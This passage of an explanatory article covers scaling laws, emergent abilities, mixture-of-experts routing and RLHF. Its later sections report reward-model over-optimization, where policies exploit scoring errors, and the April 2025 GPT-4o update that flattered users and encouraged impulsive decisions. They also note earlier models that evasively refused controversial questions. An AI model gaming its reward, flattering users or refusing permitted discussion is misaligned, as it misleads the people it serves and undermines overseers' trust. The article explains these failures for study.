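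Their compute count also left out the last layer, which turns the final vectors into token probabilities. This omission understates the computation by about 10 percent in the largest models Porian and colleagues trained and by about 90 percent in the smallest. Every run began with a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose from near zero. Small models with small compute budgets often reached their best point before the warmup ended, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. Finally, because of the large batches, small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Tuning the batch size and optimizer settings for each model size removed the rest of the gap, even though the learning rate never declined in these runs.

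All three faults shrank as the models grew, which made the fitted line too steep. Extending that line to models hundreds of times larger magnified the error. GPT-3's loss still followed the predicted trend, so the law accurately forecast the results of the training recipe OpenAI was using, even though it was a poor guide to choosing the recipe.

### An error in Chinchilla's own formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula also had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of dots in an original figure and fitted the formula again. The published constants did not match the points. At Chinchilla's scale, they imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, and Hoffmann's other two methods also give about 20. The published range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously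 narrow, since that precision would have required around 600,000 training runs.

Part of the problem was rounding. Cutting β from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up, as the original team confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

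L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

These constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter and an exponent of 0.51, so correcting the fit brought the formula into agreement with the other two methods. They also show that Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Its size penalty was already small, at 0.05, while its data penalty was 0.13, for a loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's penalties were both 0.08, for a loss of 1.97.

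*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) again confirms the original guidance after a range of changes to the method. However, the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better training text lowered it.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Losses of 2.00 and 1.97 differ only slightly, yet Chinchilla leads by 7.6 points on MMLU, and the loss formula could not have predicted that lead. Sometimes a small improvement in loss comes with a skill that smaller models seem to lack. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

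One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion, so the threshold differs between model families. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause, and suggested trying a large model that, like BERT, uses the context on both sides of a word. But Google's PaLM, which is also left-to-right, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters.

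Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 3 percent. At 70 percent per token it scores 17 percent, and at 90 percent it scores 59 percent. Accuracy per token rises in equal steps, but the score starts near zero and then climbs steeply. When the three researchers switched to measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

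Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even while accuracy was still near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds evidence from MMLU and a similar Chinese test, where the probability that models gave to the correct choice also began to climb only once their pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the question as open and criticizes Schaeffer and his coauthors for setting a very strict threshold when they counted jumps across BIG-bench.

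Scoring probably explains much of the arithmetic result, but it explains the multiple-choice results less easily. The dispute matters less for forecasting, because even if every skill improves smoothly, predicting a score on a task requires the curve for that task, which the overall loss doesn't provide. Wei and colleagues could see the hidden improvement on their six tasks but still couldn't tell at what scale accuracy would rise sharply.

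### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026 OpenAI published something developers normally keep secret, the pretraining losses of its own models over several generations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits on how far they go before they can monitor their models better. He matched the figures with what the models could do:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
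|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving open problems in mathematics |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to produce important results. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. He writes that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. His account therefore supports the older finding that researchers can predict a model's loss but not its abilities, even though he considers loss the best single measure of progress.

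The numbers have several weaknesses. They measure how well the models predict OpenAI's internal code, so they may not reflect progress on ordinary prose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that there is little test data and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the numbers aren't corrected for this change and the new tokens are longer, they understate progress after GPT-4. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

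The floor, which corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula, is also unknown, so we can't tell what share of the avoidable loss has been removed. If a perfect predictor would still have a loss of 0.3 on this code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.6, it removed about half.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to the same test set. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, researchers at Google DeepMind have raised a more basic objection, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

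The series also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The tokenizer change makes the size of the plateau uncertain. But Pachocki agrees that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increased what the models could do without lowering this loss, so a flat stretch in the series doesn't necessarily mean that progress paused. He attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems' own contributions.

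## How does mixture-of-experts save computation?

Larger models reach a lower loss, but an ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token, so doubling the parameters doubles the computation per token. If a developer also doubles the training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, training takes four times as much computation. A mixture-of-experts model is sparse, meaning it stores many parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

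### Routing a token

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the transformer's attention but replaces the small network that follows it, called the feed-forward network, with several. These are the experts, and each has its own parameters. A small router decides which experts process which token. The idea dates from 1991, and Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, brought it to large language models. Their layer computes

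y = Σ G(x)_i · E_i(x)

where x is the token's vector, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)_i is the weight the router gives that expert. Nearly all the weights are zero, and the program skips those experts. With eight experts and two in use per token (k = 2), routing works like this:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, say 0.5, 2.0, −1.0, 0.3, 1.0, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.7.
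2. It keeps the two highest scores, 2.0 for expert 2 and 1.0 for expert 5, and sets the rest to minus infinity.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, with zeros for the other six.
4. Experts 2 and 5 process the vector, and the layer outputs 0.73 · E₂(x) + 0.27 · E₅(x).

The next token may go to different experts, and each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router.

Suppose the vectors have length 512 and each expert widens them to 2,048 numbers and then narrows them again. One layer then has these parameters, in millions:

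| Part | Stored | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (four 512 × 512 matrices) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Router (512 × 8) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Experts (2 × 512 × 2,048 each) | 16.78 | 4.19 |
| Total | 17.83 | 5.25 |

A dense layer with the same number of stored parameters would need 3.4 times as much computation. The saving is less than fourfold because attention runs in full for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the rule C = 6ND must be the number of active parameters. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) likewise multiplies the number of training tokens by the operations each token activates.

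The router learns together with the rest of the network. Choosing the top two experts is all or nothing, so it provides no gradient, but the weights on their outputs do. If expert 2's output helps predict the next token, backpropagation raises that output's weight and the score expert 2 will get on similar tokens.

### Why routing collapses

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early also gets more training, so it improves faster and the router sends it still more. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts without correcting for this, its busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load. With loss terms that penalized imbalance, the ratio fell to about 1.1 and perplexity improved from 39.8 to 35.6.

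Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified these terms into a single auxiliary loss. For n experts it is

α · n · Σ f_i · P_i

where f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the router gave it. If eight experts share the work evenly, every f_i and P_i is 1/8 and the expression equals α. If one expert gets every token with full certainty, it equals 8α. Training lowers P_i in proportion to f_i, so the pressure is greatest on the busiest experts. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main task. Too much pressure sends tokens to less suitable experts just to keep the numbers even.

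They also capped the number of tokens per expert, because their TPU chips required the size of every calculation to be fixed in advance. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert accepts up to 1,024 / 8 × 1.25 = 160 tokens. Any further token skips the expert, and its vector passes unchanged to the next layer. A higher cap drops fewer tokens but wastes memory and computation on unused slots. Their experiments typically dropped less than 1 percent of tokens.

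Balancing is also possible without an auxiliary loss. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of BASE, which uses the router's scores to assign each expert an equal number of tokens. It also tested a fixed rule with no learned router, which divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick one. This rule can't collapse during training, but it ignores context, because a given token always goes to the same expert. Of the three methods compared, the version of BASE gave the best results and the fixed rule gave the worst.

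### Larger models for the same computation

Shazeer and colleagues did not yet have the transformer, so they put their layer between two LSTM layers. To isolate the effect of stored parameters, they held the computation at about 8 million multiplications per word while increasing the number of experts. With 4,096 experts, perplexity on a collection of news sentences was 24 percent lower than for ordinary models with the same computation. On a larger collection of 100 billion words, it was 39 percent lower with 65,536 experts and 68 billion parameters. Doubling the number of experts to 131,072 made the model worse.

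Switch Transformers use only one expert per token. Shazeer and colleagues had thought a router needed to send each token to at least two experts so that it could compare them. Their formula applied the softmax after choosing the top experts, so the weight of a single expert would always be 1 and the router would get no gradient. Fedus and colleagues avoided this by applying the softmax to all the scores before choosing the top one.

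"Switch Transformers" built on T5, a family of Google transformers pretrained to fill in missing text. Its 64-expert model used the same computation per token as the smaller T5-Base and matched it in one-seventh of the training time on the same hardware. The largest model, Switch-C, had 2,048 experts and 1.6 trillion parameters. It reached a given loss four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters.

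The lower loss did not always bring better results on tasks. The sparse counterpart of T5-Base scored 30.7 when fine-tuned on the factual questions of TriviaQA, against 24.5 for T5-Base. But it scored lower on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions (32.8 against 35.5). Switch-C also did worse on SQuAD (87.7 against 89.6) than a related model with similar loss, a quarter of its parameters and about ten times its computation per token. That related model was sometimes unstable in training, however. Stored parameters seem to help most with recalling facts, while other tasks depend more on the computation per token. Fedus and colleagues call this relationship poorly understood.

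In *DeepSeekMoE*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that when a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each one has to cover unrelated subjects, and several learn the same common knowledge. Their design splits each expert into smaller ones and uses proportionally more of them for each token. Choosing 8 of 64 quarter-size experts takes the same computation as choosing 2 of 16 full-size ones, but allows 4.4 billion combinations instead of 120. One or more shared experts also process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the common knowledge.

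Dai and colleagues trained several designs on the same 100 billion tokens. GShard in the table is an earlier Google design that uses two experts per token.

| Design | Stored parameters | Trillion operations per 2,000 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.2 billion | 2.9 | 2.060 |
| Switch | 2.0 billion | 2.9 | 1.881 |
| GShard | 2.0 billion | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.0 billion | 4.3 | 1.808 |
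| Dense, all experts always in use | about 2 billion | 24.6 | 1.806 |

The Switch design lowers the loss by 0.18 without extra computation. DeepSeekMoE uses about 17 percent of the computation of a dense model with the same number of parameters, and its loss is within 0.002 of that model's. But the dense model has an unusually large share of its parameters in its feed-forward layers, and a better-proportioned one might have done better.

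DeepSeekMoE 16B uses 2.8 billion of its 16.4 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek compared it with its own dense 7B model, which was trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. It also compared a preliminary 145B mixture-of-experts model with a dense 67B model.

| | Dense 7B | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Dense 67B | DeepSeekMoE 145B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, relative to the dense model | 100% | 40.5% | 100% | 28.5% |
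| TriviaQA | 59.7 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| MMLU | 48.2 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 39.4 |

Like the Switch models, the 16B model recalls facts better than the dense 7B model but does worse on a multiple-choice exam. Dai and colleagues attribute the weakness to attention, because the 16B model has only 0.5 billion attention parameters and the dense model has 2.5 billion. A version of the dense model with reduced attention had also scored poorly on tests like MMLU. If they are right, developers can correct the weakness by changing the proportion of parameters given to attention. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that earlier scaling studies mostly kept the division of computation between attention and experts fixed, and models how that division should change with the compute budget and the share of experts in use.

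### Memory and communication

Sparse models don't save memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to be available. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeekMoE 16B takes about 33 GB, though its active parameters alone would fit in 6 GB. It runs on a single 40 GB GPU, and Dai and colleagues estimate that with suitable software it could generate text nearly 2.5 times as fast as a dense 7B model.

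Larger models spread their experts over many chips. At every sparse layer, the program has to send each token's vector to the chip that holds its expert and bring the result back. Shazeer and colleagues point out that a GPU cluster can do arithmetic thousands of times faster than it can move numbers between GPUs. Each expert therefore has to do thousands of operations for every number it receives or returns, or the GPUs sit idle. For a simple expert, the ratio of operations to numbers moved equals the width of its middle layer, so wider experts make better use of the GPUs. DeepSeek's small experts have a lower ratio, and Dai and colleagues didn't split them further in the 16B model because very small experts might run less efficiently.

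Routing also splits up the batches that make GPUs fast. If 1,024 tokens each go to two of eight experts, each expert gets 256 tokens on average. With 256 experts, each gets eight, and the GPU spends much of its time loading parameters. Shazeer and colleagues addressed this by pooling the tokens from all the devices before sending them to the experts.

Because of these overheads, running time falls less than the operation count. One of Shazeer and colleagues' models beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, using 6 percent of the operations per word but about 13 percent of the GPU time. Part of the gap is because the count leaves out the output layer, but each GPU also did about a third less arithmetic per second.

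### Does the advantage grow with scale?

Clark and colleagues carried out an early systematic test. They trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer, and fitted a formula for the loss L:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Here N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts, adjusted because the benefit levels off at very high counts. For the best routing method, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. The negative b means more experts lower the loss, and the positive c means they help less as the model grows. Ten times as many experts lower the loss by about 8 percent for a model with 100 million active parameters and by about 6 percent for one with 1 billion.

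By this formula, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts performs like a dense model with 55 million parameters, an elevenfold gain. With 1 billion active parameters, the gain is less than fourfold. It disappears at 937 billion active parameters for the best method and at about 85 billion for the other two.

These cutoffs are far beyond the models Clark and colleagues trained. They are also hard to trust because every model in the study saw the same 130 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a dense model of 6.5 billion parameters, so a much larger model would lack data whether sparse or dense. Clark and colleagues expected the cutoffs to rise with more training text.

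DeepSeek's comparisons, by contrast, suggest that the savings grow with model size. The smaller mixture-of-experts model used 40.5 percent as much computation as the dense model it roughly matched, and the larger one used 28.5 percent. But the comparisons cover only two pairs of models, with different numbers of experts and mixed benchmark results.

Newer scaling laws treat stored and active parameters separately and also vary the amount of training text. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reviews this work and cites studies of models with more than 50 billion parameters, in which sparse models matched or beat dense ones while using the same or less active computation. It also explains that a sparse model saves computation by the same factor at every scale if experts improve only the constant in a scaling law, while the saving grows with scale if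 they improve the exponent. Its own analysis identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant.

Sparse models have saved computation at every size researchers have tried, but there is only weak evidence that the saving grows with size. The saving also depends on the hardware. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) argues that existing scaling laws for sparse models do not account for how efficiently real machines run them. The design with the lowest loss per operation may therefore not have the lowest loss per hour of GPU time.

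### Sparse models in 2026

Mistral AI, a French developer, publishes the number of total and active parameters in its models. The product page for its largest model, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. Gerke had reported about 49 billion active parameters for the October preview in *Large 4*. The model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, plus one shared expert, according to news.at's article *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) covers its predecessor, Large 3.

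| Model | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B (2024) | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 17% |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B (2024) | 144.6 billion | 22.2 billion | 15% |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1,050 billion | 52 billion | 5% |

Mistral Large 4 stores six times as many parameters as the dense GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many as GPT-3 does for each token. It still needs the memory of a trillion-parameter model. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4*, on the French site Mac4Ever, that the model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 610 GB and needs four data-center GPUs. The active parameters alone would take up about 26 GB.

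The smaller models that Mistral released with Large 3, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, are dense. One likely reason is that people often run small models on a laptop or a single GPU, where memory tends to run out before computing power does.

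## What does training on human feedback do?

A pretrained language model only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, points out that a model given a quiz question about the capital of Italy may add another quiz question, because such questions often come in lists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, helps turn such a model into an assistant. People compare the model's outputs, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the second network scores highly.

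### Why predicting text is not enough

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows GPT-3's response to a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, which is a plausible way for a web page to continue.

A larger model would predict web pages better, but predicting web pages is a different goal from following instructions. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, add that the pretraining loss doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a poor choice between synonyms. A model that imitates human text also copies human mistakes. If half of people believe a misconception, the model will repeat it about half the time.

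### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation and takes an action, and a number called the reward measures how well it did. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the reward comes at the end of the response. Suppose a model writes two responses to the same prompt and they earn rewards of 1 and 3. Training compares each reward with their average, 2, and makes the tokens of the better response more probable and those of the worse one less probable. This requires only a score for each response, not a correct answer to copy. Most early work on RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

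Finding the right score is the hard part. Video games have a built-in score, but nobody can write a formula that measures how good a summary is. People can't score every attempt either, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network to stand in for the human judge. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which usually took them three to five seconds. The network, called a reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that explained their choices:

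P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The same formula works for text. If a reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's, in an adjustment almost three times as large as the first. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

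Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a scoring formula, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. But in the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

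A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no scoring formula, from 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model hadn't been trained on such play and couldn't evaluate it accurately.

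### From robots to language models

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the rate was 43 percent. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but allowing for length lowered the preference rate by only about 5 points. The experiment didn't test whether an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries would have helped as much, because collecting them was too expensive, so part of the advantage may reflect more human work.

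Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to instructions of all kinds, almost five years after the robot experiments. They built their model, InstructGPT, from GPT-3 in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, many of which OpenAI's customers had submitted. Fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts produced the starting model.
2. **Comparisons.** For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from these pairs.
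3. **Reinforcement learning.** The starting model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the parameters.

The last step includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The full reward is

R = r − β · ln(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the model being trained gives the response and p_start is the probability the starting model gave it. Take β = 0.1. A response with a score of 1.5 that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.3, which leaves 1.2. A response with a score of 2.0 that has become 22,000 times as likely loses 1.0, which leaves 1.0. The second response has the higher score, but training favors the first.

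The average of this logarithm over the model's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Stiennon and colleagues penalize it to keep the model from repeating one kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behavior. Reinforcement learning improved on demonstrations alone, with contractors preferring the full model to a demonstration-only version 73 percent of the time. On tasks that should use only the text supplied, such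 as summarizing, InstructGPT models made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. This additional training took less than 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

Contractors preferred the small model's responses to customers' requests, but that doesn't mean it knew more than GPT-3. The prompts came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but contractors also preferred InstructGPT on prompts written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and French–English translation. Mixing ordinary next-token training into the last step reversed much, but not all, of this decline.

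RLHF teaches a model the preferences of particular people. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, they followed instructions written by OpenAI, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, while InstructGPT answered that nobody can predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

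### New abilities or better use of old ones?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of various exams:

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

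Individual scores rose and fell, perhaps partly by chance, but the average hardly changed. However, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 3 to 5 percent higher on medical questions before this tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matches its accuracy fairly well, and that RLHF weakens the match even when accuracy improves.

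*LIMA* (2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a few examples should be enough for the later training, and the LIMA project collected only 1,000. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model. Without adaptation, the models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. An adaptation of 4,358 bits, about as much as 550 characters of plain text, raised one model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. That is too little information to teach a model school mathematics, so it must have acquired most of the skill earlier.

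The evidence suggests that RLHF, as OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 and GPT-4, mostly drew out abilities that pretraining had already produced. But feedback can also teach a new skill, since Christiano and colleagues' robot had no pretraining and learned to do a backflip from human comparisons alone.

### Over-optimizing the reward model

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and training hard against it exploits its errors. As Stiennon and colleagues trained harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Their reward models also favored longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the better version higher only 63 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 76 percent of the time.

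Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one, treating its score as the true reward.

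The true reward rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The simplest method of optimization, called best-of-n, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the true reward follows

R = d(α − βd)

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. (This β is not the one in the drift penalty.) For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

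Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it makes sense because the penalty limits how far a model moves and doesn't make the reward model more accurate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their formulas to work out how much drift a given set of human judgments can support.

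### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch. The model did well on the standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, so the company released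 it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models has a section against such behavior. This failure differs somewhat from the one Gao and colleagues measured, because a more accurate reward model would not have fixed it. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, even a perfect model of their clicks will reward it.

### Training without a reward model

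RLHF is also complicated, because it trains several networks and has to generate new text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. For a given reward r and drift penalty β, the best possible policy gives each response the probability

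p_new = p_start · e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β · ln(p_new / p_start) + β · ln Z

Z is impractical to compute, but it is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the comparison formula gives a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

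loss = −ln sigmoid(β · ln(p_new / p_start)_preferred − β · ln(p_new / p_start)_rejected)

At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.5 the scaled difference between the log ratios is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69. The predicted preference rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. Ordinary backpropagation can do all of this training on a fixed set of comparisons.

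On the Reddit task, GPT-4 as judge chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO 58 percent of the time. Rafailov and colleagues tested models with at most 6 billion parameters and left open whether DPO also suffers from over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that it does, that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, and that correcting for length doesn't remove the problem.

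### Feedback from AI systems

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, for training a model to avoid harm without human labels for harmfulness. People supply only about ten written principles and a few examples.

The method begins with a model already trained to be helpful. If asked how to break into a neighbor's wifi, the model might recommend an app. The researchers then prompt it to criticize its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it, which turns the advice into a warning about privacy and the law. They fine-tune a pretrained model on many such rewritten answers. In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses, and an AI system judges which one better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these judgments and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest works like RLHF.

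Crowdworkers preferred models trained with the new method to models trained on human labels for harmfulness. The earlier models had often refused to discuss controversial questions because workers had rewarded evasive answers. For the new comparison, workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which suited the new method because it was designed to produce such responses.

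Ten principles are also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels. But the final training still optimizes a learned reward model, so over-optimization remains possible. Bai and colleagues also warn that automated feedback may make decisions harder to see.

### Human preferences in 2026

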